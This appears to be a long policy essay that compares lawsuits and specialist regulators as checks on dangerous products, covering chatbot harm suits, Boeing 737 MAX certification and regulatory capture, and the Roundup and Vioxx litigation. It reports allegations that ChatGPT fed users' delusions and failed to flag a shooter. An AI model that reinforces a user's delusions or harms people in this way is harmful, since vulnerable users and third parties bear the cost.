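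Galanter thought that people with few resources could close the gap by organising, and the families' lawyers have partly done so. The Social Media Victims Law Center represented the plaintiffs in all five settled Character.AI cases and is involved in many of the ChatGPT suits. Like a large company, it can share evidence and experts between cases. But it cannot refuse a good offer to win a precedent, because the families are entitled to decide whether to settle.

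Confidential settlements also keep other parents and regulators from learning what the company knew. States can limit this secrecy. A Florida statute, for example, voids any agreement that conceals a public hazard, although it is uncertain how far the statute covers chatbots.

Arbitration clauses can keep a dispute out of court. A company's terms of use may require customers to take complaints to a private arbitrator, who usually hears them without a jury or an audience. At the hearing where Garcia testified, another mother said that Character.AI had forced her into arbitration under terms her son supposedly accepted at 15, and that those terms capped the company's liability at $100. The company denied claiming that cap in her case.

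Funding can also affect the research that experts rely on. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, Exxon helped fund academic studies that found juries' punitive awards unpredictable, then cited them in its appeal. The Supreme Court noted the funding in *Exxon Shipping v. Baker* (2008) and declined to rely on the studies, though it still cut the award. A developer could fund studies of chatbots and mental health in the same way, and a trial judge, with less time than the Supreme Court, might not notice who paid for them.

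Even so, courts are probably harder to capture than an agency. Many courts assign judges at random, so a company cannot win over the judge in advance. Jurors serve for one case and cannot expect a job with the defendant. Judges publish their reasoning, which anyone can criticize, as happened with Conway's ruling on speech.

Each protection has gaps. A single judge, Ethan Schulman, now has all 33 coordinated ChatGPT suits in San Francisco. Jurors give no reasons for their verdicts, and sympathy for a dead child may sway them against a company as easily as money sways others in its favour. Many state judges also have to win elections. A coal executive spent $3 million to help elect a West Virginia judge, who then voted to overturn a $50 million verdict against the executive's company. The Supreme Court held in *Caperton v. Massey* (2009) that the judge should have stepped aside.

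Eight states, including West Virginia, sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, mainly alleging that it falsely claimed its products were safe. Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) points out that nine state courts will now consider many of the same claims. That makes the courts hard to capture, but it also makes their rulings hard to predict. Two other suits arose after Stein-Erik Soelberg murdered his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then killed himself. Her estate sued in state court and his sued in federal court, both alleging that ChatGPT fed his delusions. A federal judge allowed the two suits to proceed side by side, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, so two courts may reach different conclusions about the same chatbot.

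### From one victim to a catastrophe

The case closest to a catastrophe is the shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada, where Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in February 2026 before dying by suicide. OpenAI had closed the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations about armed violence, but did not tell the police. Survivors, victims' families, the provincial government and the school district have brought 41 suits. The plaintiffs claim that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026). OpenAI says the account's activity did not meet its threshold for notifying the police.

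The plaintiffs could use this evidence to argue that OpenAI failed to comply with its own threshold, or that the threshold was too high to be adequate. But a court will reach neither question if OpenAI had no duty to warn. One plaintiff relies on a rule from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), which requires psychotherapists to take reasonable care to protect a person whom a patient threatens. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, and that none of the account's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. The second point would matter even more after a biological attack, because the attacker might never name a victim. Plaintiffs in such a case would have a stronger argument that the developer helped the attacker than that it failed to report him.

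A court can step in early when a specific person knows she is in danger. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI and said that ChatGPT had fed her stalker's delusions. A San Francisco judge ordered the company to keep his account blocked and hand over his chat logs within days, as Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports. People who might die in a future catastrophe cannot tell that they will be the victims, and they have no case to bring to a judge.

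Rulings in the suicide cases on products, speech and misuse by a user would help determine whether a suit over a catastrophe could reach a jury. Bystanders would have one advantage over users, because they never agreed to an arbitration clause. But a jury's opinion of how a chatbot should answer a suicidal teenager would be little use in judging a test for help with biological weapons, or the safeguards around a model that nobody outside the company was using. There might also be no chat log if the attacker had stolen the model and run it on his own computers.

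A large group of victims can pay for a lawsuit more easily than a small one, because its members can share lawyers, experts and evidence, but it has more trouble collecting damages. Character.AI, which had weak revenue and had faced several suits over the deaths of minors, went bankrupt in October 2026 (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Bankruptcy normally halts private suits against a company and leaves the plaintiffs to share what remains with its other creditors.

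## How the aviation regulator approved the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the specialist agency that regulates aircraft safety in the United States, judged the Boeing 737 MAX's safeguards before anyone had died, whereas the families suing chatbot companies asked courts to judge safeguards after a death. The FAA certified the plane in March 2017. On October 29, 2018, a MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed minutes after leaving Addis Ababa and killed 157 more, bringing the total to 346.

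Both planes had new flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. A faulty sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots struggled to bring it back up. In its review of the plane, the FAA (2021) listed the software's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated nose-down commands as the first two safety issues.

### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

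A manufacturer has to show that a new aircraft meets the safety rules, and the FAA has to confirm that it does. American law lets the FAA delegate much of this checking to qualified people outside government, including the manufacturer's own staff. The FAA has done this for more than 50 years, and aviation authorities in other countries do it too.

Under a system it set up in 2005, the FAA authorises a unit inside the company to act on its behalf. The unit's members, known as authorised representatives, run or check the tests and approve designs. The FAA is supposed to review the riskiest parts of their work before it issues a certificate. Boeing employed the representatives who worked on the MAX, so they had much the same conflict of interest as company-paid auditors.

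The FAA meant to delegate routine matters and keep for itself anything new or critical to safety. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the FAA delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the plane, Boeing had 79 of 91.

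The number of delegated tasks does not by itself show that the FAA delegated too much. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reports the findings of a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The team thought extensive delegation could be safe if the FAA stayed closely involved, but found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently.

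### What happened to MCAS

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them in a different position, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The plane had two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

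Boeing first designed MCAS for sharp turns at high speed, which airline pilots rarely make. Test flights then showed poor handling near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to cover low speeds and raised the maximum stabiliser movement per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The House Committee reconstructed what Boeing knew at each stage and what information reached the FAA.

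| Date | Inside Boeing | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot takes more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and calls the result "catastrophic" | No evidence that anyone told the agency |
| June 2013 | Staff plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, since a "new function" could mean more certification work and pilot training. An authorised representative agrees | No evidence that the representative told the agency |
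| March 2016 | Managers approve the more powerful MCAS. Hours later, Boeing asks to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual | The FAA agrees to the removal. The officials who agreed learn of the redesign only after the Lion Air crash |
| June 2016 | After a test flight, a representative worries about faulty sensor data, but colleagues dismiss the concern | The representative does not tell the agency |

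Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly correct an MCAS malfunction, and FAA guidance allowed it to assume they would react within four seconds. But the pilots in the two crashes faced several alarms at once, and Boeing had taken MCAS out of their manual. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew recovered the same plane from the same fault after a third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, told them to cut power to the stabiliser. The next crew had no such help and countered more than 20 MCAS activations before the plane crashed.

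Boeing also had a financial reason to avoid extra training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required simulator sessions for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 planes on firm order and options on another 191, so the requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

One of the errors that the Joint Authorities Technical Review found was in a calculation. Boeing classed a certain MCAS failure as "hazardous", which meant that its probability could be no higher than 1 in 10 million. The safety assessment reached that figure by multiplying the probability of the failure by 1 in 1,000, the assumed chance that the plane would be in a particular part of its flight range:

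1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000.

A system that failed ten times in 100,000 could therefore pass. The reviewers objected that the 1-in-1,000 figure came from guidance on choosing test flights and that using it here was not standard practice. The figure was also unsuitable for false alarms, because a broken sensor could activate MCAS in ordinary flight, as it did in both crashes.

An FAA engineer could have caught this mistake more easily than a jury, but only with the right documents. Boeing gave the agency a summary of its hazard analysis that left out the detailed assumptions and came too late for the agency to influence the design. Boeing also did not update some of the safety documents when it extended MCAS to low speeds, and it spread its description of the software across several files. A frontier developer could similarly leave a regulator with outdated safety documents by retraining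 a model after the regulator had reviewed its tests.

In 2021 the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG), which audits the FAA, found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. The 737 dates from 1967, and the rules for modified aircraft let a manufacturer show compliance mainly for the parts it has changed. That made it easier to miss how a new system would interact with old ones and with the crew. In the terms used for AI safety protocols, the FAA and Boeing largely complied with the process, but the process was not adequate.

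The FAA judged badly again after the first crash. In November 2018 it ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for handling a runaway stabiliser. The following month, it estimated in an internal analysis that, without a permanent fix, the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the MAX three days after the Ethiopian crash, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

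### Theories of capture

The House Committee attributed the FAA's weak oversight to "regulatory capture". The idea owes most to the economist George Stigler, who argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. They can use it to keep out competitors and keep prices high. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air routes and fares and had not admitted a new major airline since 1938. Airlines each gained enough to make lobbying worthwhile, but the loss to any one passenger was too small to campaign against.

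Stigler's theory fits price controls better than safety rules. An aircraft manufacturer mainly wants fast approval and few expensive changes. Later economists studied how a company might get such favours from an agency. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole (1991) modelled a regulator who knows things about a company that the legislature does not. The company gains if the regulator keeps quiet, so it has a reason to reward the regulator, perhaps with a job.

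The evidence is mixed on whether officials are more lenient towards firms that might later hire them. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But a 2015 study of lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, found that those who left for private law firms had generally been tougher in their earlier cases, possibly to show off their skill. James Kwak, a law professor, has described a subtler influence, in which officials come to share an industry's outlook because they respect its experts and see them every day.

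*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, requires more proof of capture than a decision that pleases the industry. Anyone alleging capture should say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended and plausibly caused the move. The book also distinguishes strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, where the regulation still does more good than harm.

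### Capture, too few experts, or missing information

The House Committee's best evidence of capture is that FAA managers twice overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing, once over protecting the MAX's rudder cable and once over lightning protection on another plane, the 787. In a 2020 draft survey, 56 percent of staff in the FAA's certification service thought outside influence on the agency was affecting safety. The FAA had also been lenient about penalties. In 2015 it settled a series of enforcement cases against Boeing for $12 million, with up to $24 million more due if the company broke the agreement. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that Boeing had missed some of its obligations and that the FAA had not sought the extra money.

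This evidence suggests that the FAA was too close to Boeing, but neither overruled decision involved MCAS, and the survey measured only opinions. The career of Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety at the time of the crashes, is also weaker evidence than it may seem. He left the agency in 2013 for the aerospace industry's trade association and returned in 2017, so he was away when Boeing redesigned MCAS and when the FAA certified the plane.

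The FAA's shortage of experts explains more of what happened to MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA office overseeing Boeing may have had too few specialists on the project, and that some of its engineers had little experience with key parts of the plane. The agency had very few experts in how people interact with machines, although the safety of MCAS depended on how pilots would react. The same office had to both certify aircraft and supervise Boeing's representatives. An earlier audit had found that the FAA's supervision tended to turn up minor matters such as paperwork errors. Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) reports that the FAA was still struggling with limited engineering resources almost two years after the second crash.

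The FAA's lack of information is the problem most directly linked to the crashes. At least four of Boeing's authorised representatives knew about the 10-second simulator result, and the House Committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing said it had no duty to share the documents containing the result. The officials who decided on pilot training did not know that MCAS had become more powerful. The Department of Transportation OIG found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. But some FAA staff may have received briefings on the software, and the reviewers from the foreign authorities could not establish what those briefings contained. The FAA could also have asked more questions.

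Boeing's secrecy is some evidence against the strongest version of the capture theory, because the company would have had less to hide if it controlled the FAA. In 2013, Boeing employees worried that calling MCAS a new function would bring more scrutiny, which suggests that they expected the FAA to do its job if it knew the facts.

Capture may still help explain why the agency knew so little. In 2012, Congress passed a law requiring the FAA to work with industry to improve its certification process. An FAA manager (Bahrami) and a Boeing employee led the advisory committee, and the FAA responded partly by expanding delegation. Industry influence therefore helped make the agency more dependent on manufacturers for information. Whether this meets Carpenter and Moss's test for capture depends on what one thinks the public interest required at the time. Flying had become extremely safe under a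 system that already relied on delegation, and Congress could reasonably have thought that more delegation would free FAA engineers for harder work.

### Capture in AI policy

Kevin Wei and three colleagues made an early attempt to apply these ideas to AI in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how industry could influence regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or steering which problems officials work on. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned companies' control of information. The experts were mostly concerned that capture would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that favoured some goals over others.

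The study is a useful list of things to look for, but 17 interviews cannot show how often any of them changes a policy. Anthropic's letter about SB 1047 may come closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test. The company's request to drop the proposed state agency and the legislators' decision to do so are both on record. The test also requires proof that dropping the agency was against the public interest, and that proof is missing.

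In November 2025 The New York Times reported that David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and his investment firm still had stakes in hundreds of companies with ties to AI. Sacks denied any conflict of interest, and the White House had given him ethics waivers. Such holdings give an adviser a motive to favour the industry, but one who already believed in light regulation might have given the same advice without them. Researchers cannot yet compare the decisions of captured and independent AI regulators, because few agencies have made any. The Boeing case suggests that researchers should look first at who supplies the test results and whether the agency could repeat the tests itself.

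### What the courts decided

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA. The company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's pilot-training group about MCAS. It agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly as compensation to airlines, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept to the terms.

The only person to face trial was one of those pilots, Mark Forkner, who had asked the FAA to take MCAS out of the manual. Prosecutors said that he later learned about the redesign and concealed it. His lawyers said that Boeing's engineers had kept information from him and that he was a scapegoat. A Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022 after deliberating for less than two hours. The jury had to decide whether he had committed fraud, so it had no reason to consider whether MCAS was well designed.

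In October 2022 Reed O'Connor, the federal judge in Boeing's case, ruled that the passengers were legally victims of the conspiracy, because an honest account of MCAS would have led the FAA to require better training, which would have prevented the crashes. He did not have to rule on whether a careful manufacturer would have used two sensors.

The Justice Department decided in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but O'Connor rejected the plea deal. Prosecutors then made a new agreement that avoided a conviction, and O'Connor dismissed the case at their request in November 2025. He wrote that the new agreement failed to secure the accountability the public needed, but that he could not block the dismissal for that reason.

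The families' civil suits could have led courts to judge the MAX's design, but Boeing settled nearly all the Lion Air cases. In November 2021 it accepted responsibility for the Ethiopian crash and admitted that the MAX had been unsafe, and in return the families gave up their claims for punitive damages. Juries then had to decide only the amount of compensation. In the first such trial, four years later, a Chicago jury awarded about $28 million to the family of one victim, Shikha Garg.

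Boeing's shareholders sued its directors in Delaware, where the company is registered, accusing them of failing to oversee safety. In September 2021 a judge allowed the case to continue, noting that no board committee had been responsible for the safety of Boeing's planes. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. No court in any of these cases fully judged the engineering, even though the evidence was unusually good. The most detailed public account of the design came from investigators, including the House Committee, which received about 600,000 pages of records.

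### The accident record

The MAX is an exception in an industry that has become very safe. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of passengers dying in airline accidents or attacks fell about 39-fold, from one death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–22. The second period includes both MAX crashes.

The American record was even better. According to the House Committee, US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, on more than 10 million flights a year. Deaths stayed rare until January 2025, when an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The collision raised questions about how the FAA managed the airspace, but not about how it had certified the airliner.

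These figures are the main evidence for specialist regulation, though regulators don't deserve all the credit. Jet engines became more reliable and simulators improved training. Airlines also have their own reasons to avoid crashes, which frighten customers and lead to lawsuits. Still, agencies made some precautions universal. After an airliner flew into a Virginia mountainside in December 1974, the FAA required large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. Such crashes became much rarer. The FAA's rule applied to every large American airline at once, whereas the court in *The T.J. Hooper* could hold one owner liable for lacking a working radio only after barges had been lost.

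The Joint Authorities Technical Review put the recent worldwide average at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. The MAX crashed twice in roughly half a million flights, at least ten times the average rate. Regulators could recognise the problem within five months because they could inspect the wreckage and flight recorders and had a good baseline, which an AI regulator would start without.

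### The reforms of 2020

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law was bipartisan, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Statements on DOT Inspector General’s Second Report* (2021). It addressed all three explanations for the FAA's failure:

- **Information.** Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that move the flight controls without a pilot's command.
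- **Expertise.** The FAA must check a company's assumptions about pilots before it delegates approval of a new critical feature. The Act also authorised money to hire specialists.
- **Independence.** The FAA approves the individual employees who act on its behalf, and it can fine a company whose managers put pressure on them.

Boeing soon won an exception to another part of the Act. Congress had barred the FAA from certifying airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern crew-alerting system, and two new versions of the MAX were going to miss the deadline. Boeing argued that different alerts on different versions could confuse pilots who flew more than one. Congress waived the deadline for both but required other safety improvements across the MAX fleet. Critics could see this as capture of the legislature, though Boeing's safety argument was serious.

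The reforms concentrated on design, but the next serious failure was in manufacturing. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had not replaced four bolts. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing's training and supervision and found that the FAA had overseen the company poorly.

As of June 2026, the FAA had not completed two of the 14 changes that the Department of Transportation's inspector general recommended in 2021. One was to update the rule on modified aircraft to address new technology in old designs. The other was to set clearer procedures for the FAA group that evaluates pilot training, the group Boeing admitted deceiving.

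## Roundup and drug labels, where regulators and juries disagreed

In Boeing's cases, the courts largely left the FAA's engineering judgements alone. In the lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, juries had to decide whether it causes cancer, a question a specialist agency had already answered, and several disagreed with the agency.

Monsanto began selling Roundup, whose active ingredient was glyphosate, in 1974. The label carried no cancer warning, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which must approve a pesticide and its label before sale, had not required one. The German company Bayer bought Monsanto in 2018 and inherited the lawsuits brought by users who had developed non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer. Bayer has faced about 200,000 claims, according to WFTV's *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer*.

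### Two expert bodies and one chemical

The EPA classed glyphosate as a possible carcinogen in 1985, reversed that in 1991, and has since repeatedly found it unlikely to cause cancer in people. Regulators in Canada, Australia, Japan and the European Union agree. But in 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency, IARC, classed it as "probably carcinogenic".

IARC and the EPA disagreed partly because they ask different questions. IARC considers whether a substance can cause cancer at some dose, while the EPA considers whether it is likely to do so at the doses people receive. IARC relied on published research, and the EPA also counted unpublished studies that manufacturers had submitted.

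Studies of people have produced mixed results on whether glyphosate is linked to lymphoma. Gabriella Andreotti and colleagues, in "Glyphosate Use and Cancer Incidence in the Agricultural Health Study" (2018), followed about 54,000 pesticide applicators and found no overall link. A year later, Luoping Zhang and colleagues pooled six studies and estimated that the most exposed people had a 41 percent higher risk.

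Even the second figure would not be enough for a typical plaintiff, who has to show a probability above 50 percent that glyphosate caused their lymphoma. If the figure is right, 141 heavily exposed people develop lymphoma for every 100 who would have done so anyway, so glyphosate caused 41 of the 141 cases, or 29 percent. The plaintiffs' experts argued for a higher probability by pointing to unusually heavy exposure and trying to rule out other causes, which are hard to rule out because the disease usually has no known cause.

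The EPA's reasoning had weaknesses too. In 2022 a federal appeals court set aside the agency's latest finding that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer, partly because the EPA had admitted that it could not settle the question for non-Hodgkin lymphoma. The court left Roundup on the market. The EPA expected to finish a new assessment in late 2026, according to The National Law Review's *Monsanto Wins First Roundup® (Glyphosate) Trial*.

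### What the juries decided

Only a couple of dozen cases have reached a jury. The table lists some of the main ones.

| Trial | Jury's decision | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson, San Francisco, August 2018 | $289 million | Cut to $20.5 million |
| Hardeman, San Francisco, March 2019 | $80 million | Cut to $25 million |
| Pilliod (a couple), Oakland, May 2019 | $2.055 billion | Cut to $87 million |
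| Clark, Los Angeles, October 2021 | For Monsanto | |
| Stephens, San Bernardino, December 2021 | For Monsanto | |
| Durnell, St. Louis, October 2023 | $1.25 million | Overturned in June 2026 |
| Caranci, Philadelphia, October 2023 | $175 million | Upheld on appeal in 2025 |
| Dennis, San Diego, October 2023 | $332 million | Cut to $28 million, then sent back for reconsideration in October 2026 |
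| Anderson and two others, Jefferson City, November 2023 | $1.56 billion | Cut to $611 million |
| McKivison, Philadelphia, January 2024 | $2.25 billion | Cut to $400 million |
| Barnes, Georgia, March 2025 | $2.1 billion | Bayer said it would appeal |
| Aretino and two others, St. Louis, October 2026 | For Monsanto | |

Judges made the awards much more consistent, at least in California, by reducing them. The four winning verdicts there ranged from $80 million to about $1 billion per plaintiff, a factor of 13. After the reductions, they ranged from $20.5 million to about $43 million, a factor of two. The judges mostly cut punitive damages, which the Supreme Court has said should rarely be ten or more times the compensation for the injury.

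Judges did much less to make the winner predictable. In Philadelphia, one jury awarded $3.5 million in December 2023, another awarded $2.25 billion the next month, and a third sided with Monsanto in March. The plaintiffs differed in exposure and illness, and the judges did not all admit the same evidence, so some of the variation may have been justified. But each jury had to decide whether the same chemical could cause the same disease, and the differences between plaintiffs can hardly explain a range from nothing to $2.25 billion.

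### When approval ends a lawsuit

Federal law can displace state law, including tort law, under a doctrine called preemption. Congress sometimes writes a preemption clause into a statute. Without one, a court may still find preemption if a company could not obey both federal and state law. The Supreme Court applied preemption to approved products in three decisions on medical devices and medicines.

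In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled on a suit over a balloon catheter that burst in Charles Riegel's artery after his doctor inflated it beyond the pressure on its label. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had given the device full premarket approval, a review that took an average of 1,200 hours. The federal statute on medical devices barred states from adding safety requirements, and the Court held that this blocked Riegel's claims over the catheter's design and label. In 1996 the Court had allowed a suit over a pacemaker part that the FDA had checked for similarity to a device already on sale, a review that took an average of 20 hours. Patients can still sue a company that broke the FDA's own rules.

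Federal law on prescription drugs has no such clause. *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) concerned Diana Levine, a musician who lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinic injected her with an anti-nausea drug that reached an artery. The FDA-approved label warned of this danger but did not forbid the method of injection. A Vermont jury awarded her about $7 million, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict. FDA rules allowed Wyeth to strengthen a warning first and seek approval afterwards, so the company could have obeyed both the FDA and the jury. To block the suit, Wyeth would have needed "clear evidence" that the FDA would have rejected the stronger warning.

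In *Merck Sharp & Dohme v. Albrecht* (2019), more than 500 patients claimed that Fosamax, a drug for brittle bones, had caused unusual thigh fractures. Merck had proposed a warning about "stress fractures", and the FDA had refused to approve its wording. The Supreme Court held that a judge, not a jury, must decide whether the FDA would have rejected an adequate warning, because judges are better at interpreting an agency's decisions. The company must show that it fully informed the agency of the reasons for such a warning and that the agency informed the company that it would not approve it.

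### Monsanto v. Durnell

John Durnell used Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin lymphoma. In 2023 a Missouri jury rejected most of his claims but awarded him $1.25 million because Monsanto had failed to warn him. KCUR's *U.S. Supreme Court backs Monsanto over Missouri man* (2026) reports that Monsanto's lawyer, Paul Clement, urged the Supreme Court not to "let a single Missouri jury second-guess" the EPA.

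On June 25, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the award by seven votes to two in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*. The federal pesticide statute bars states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. Justice Brett Kavanaugh reasoned that a failure-to-warn verdict is such a requirement, since it makes a company pay for leaving a warning out. Before approving a label, the EPA must decide that it contains every necessary warning, and the manufacturer must then use that label. Durnell's claim would therefore have required a label that federal law did not allow. Kavanaugh relied heavily on *Riegel*, because the medical device clause in that case is almost identical to the pesticide one.

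Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, pointed to another part of the statute, which makes approval only "prima facie" evidence that a label is lawful. Other evidence can outweigh it. An approved label may therefore still lack a necessary warning, and a state jury that penalises the omission is enforcing the same duty as the federal statute. She noted that in 1999 the EPA approved a label for a Roundup product without a warning that it might leak, and then fined Monsanto because the label lacked one.

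Kavanaugh replied that this part of the statute concerns the EPA's own enforcement, not state lawsuits, and that Monsanto was relying on the EPA's specific conclusion about cancer. Jackson's reading gives more weight to the possibility that the agency is wrong or out of date, but Kavanaugh's better explains why Congress titled the clause "Uniformity", since juries in 50 states could hardly produce a uniform label. Kavanaugh answered the worry about new evidence by noting that manufacturers must report it, that the EPA must review each pesticide every 15 years, and that anyone can petition the agency and sue if it refuses to act.

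Under the decision, a state can still ban Roundup, though it cannot require a cancer warning on the label. The justices did not decide whether glyphosate causes cancer. The ruling may matter well beyond pesticides, because the law firm Dechert lists over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and certain foods among the products with similar preemption clauses.

### The first trial afterwards, and the settlements

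That October, a St. Louis jury heard a suit by three women, one of whom had died before the trial. Their claims that Roundup was defectively designed and that Monsanto had been negligent and fraudulent did not depend on the label. A lawyer for the women accused the company of ghostwriting scientific papers and engineering a dubious EPA approval, according to Law360's *Monsanto Starts First Roundup Trial Since High Court Ruling*. The women's lawyers asked for $10 million to $30 million each, but the jury found for Monsanto, according to Salvatore (2026), *Monsanto Cleared In Latest Roundup Trial After $90M Ask*. Bayer argues that *Durnell* blocks claims like theirs too, but plaintiffs' lawyers disagree, according to The Straits Times' *Bayer wins Roundup weedkiller cancer trial while awaiting settlement ruling*.

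Most Roundup claims will never reach a jury. In 2020 Bayer announced agreements worth $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion to settle more than 100,000 of them. It had expected 20 or more trials a year if it kept litigating, and gave "uncertain jury outcomes" as one reason to settle, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Court Approves Second Roundup® (Glyphosate) Settlement* (2026).

Bayer also tried to take the scientific question away from juries. Its 2020 plan for future claims included a panel of expert scientists, according to AgWeb's *Bayer Proposes Class Settlement Deal in Monsanto’s Roundup Litigation*. The panel would have decided whether Roundup can cause lymphoma, and its answer would have bound both sides. Federal judge Vince Chhabria doubted that he could lawfully replace judges and juries with a panel, or that people not yet ill should have to accept its answer while the science was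 still developing. Bayer withdrew the plan.

On November 20, 2026, a Missouri judge approved another settlement, worth up to $7.25 billion over two decades. It covers people who are already ill or fall ill later, with average payments of $10,000 to $165,000 depending on age, exposure and severity. *Durnell* made the settlement more attractive to claimants, and some who had opted out asked to return, according to Bayer's *Roundup™ Litigation*. Edwin Hardeman's reduced award was about 150 times the highest of these averages, although he had the same kind of cancer as the claimants and relied on much of the same science.

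### The case for each side

Justice Antonin Scalia made the best argument against juries in *Riegel*. A jury sees the patient whom a device has injured but not the patients it has helped, so it will tend to demand too much safety. The agency has to consider both groups. The court in *Helling* overlooked the healthy patients in the same way. The Roundup verdicts show a second problem with juries. Awards ranged from nothing to $2 billion, so a company cannot learn from them how much care to take.

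David Kessler, a former head of the FDA, and the law professor David Vladeck argued the other side in a 2008 article. An agency approves a product using limited evidence, mostly from the manufacturer, and has few staff to monitor it afterwards. Injured people have a reason to investigate, and discovery lets them see documents the agency never asked for.

The Roundup suits provide some support for this. Monsanto's internal emails, which became public in 2017, showed its staff discussing how to write papers that outside scientists would sign. Mother Jones' *It just got harder to sue over glyphosate* (2026) reports that in December 2025 a journal retracted an influential paper from 2000 that had found glyphosate safe, after its editor announced that the authors had not disclosed Monsanto's role. The article claims that *Durnell* was based on a different ghostwritten study, but the majority relied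 on the statute and the EPA's approval.

The emails show that Monsanto tried to influence the research on glyphosate, but they don't show that glyphosate causes cancer. A regulator could discount the retracted paper and still reach the same conclusion from other studies. The lawsuits led Bayer to remove glyphosate from the Roundup it sells to American households. That either protected people whom the EPA had left at risk or took a safe product off the market, depending on whether IARC or the EPA is right.

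### What the Vioxx lawsuits found

People who defend lawsuits as a check on regulators often cite Vioxx, a Merck painkiller that the FDA approved in 1999. In 2000 a trial called VIGOR found about five times as many heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx as among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck suggested that naproxen protected the heart. The FDA could not yet order label changes, so it added a warning about heart risks only in April 2002, after long negotiations with Merck.

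Merck withdrew Vioxx on September 30, 2004, after another trial found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among patients taking it as among those taking a placebo. Some patients had already sued, but no jury reached a verdict until August 2005, almost a year after the withdrawal. FDA scientists estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States, which neither the agency nor the courts had prevented.

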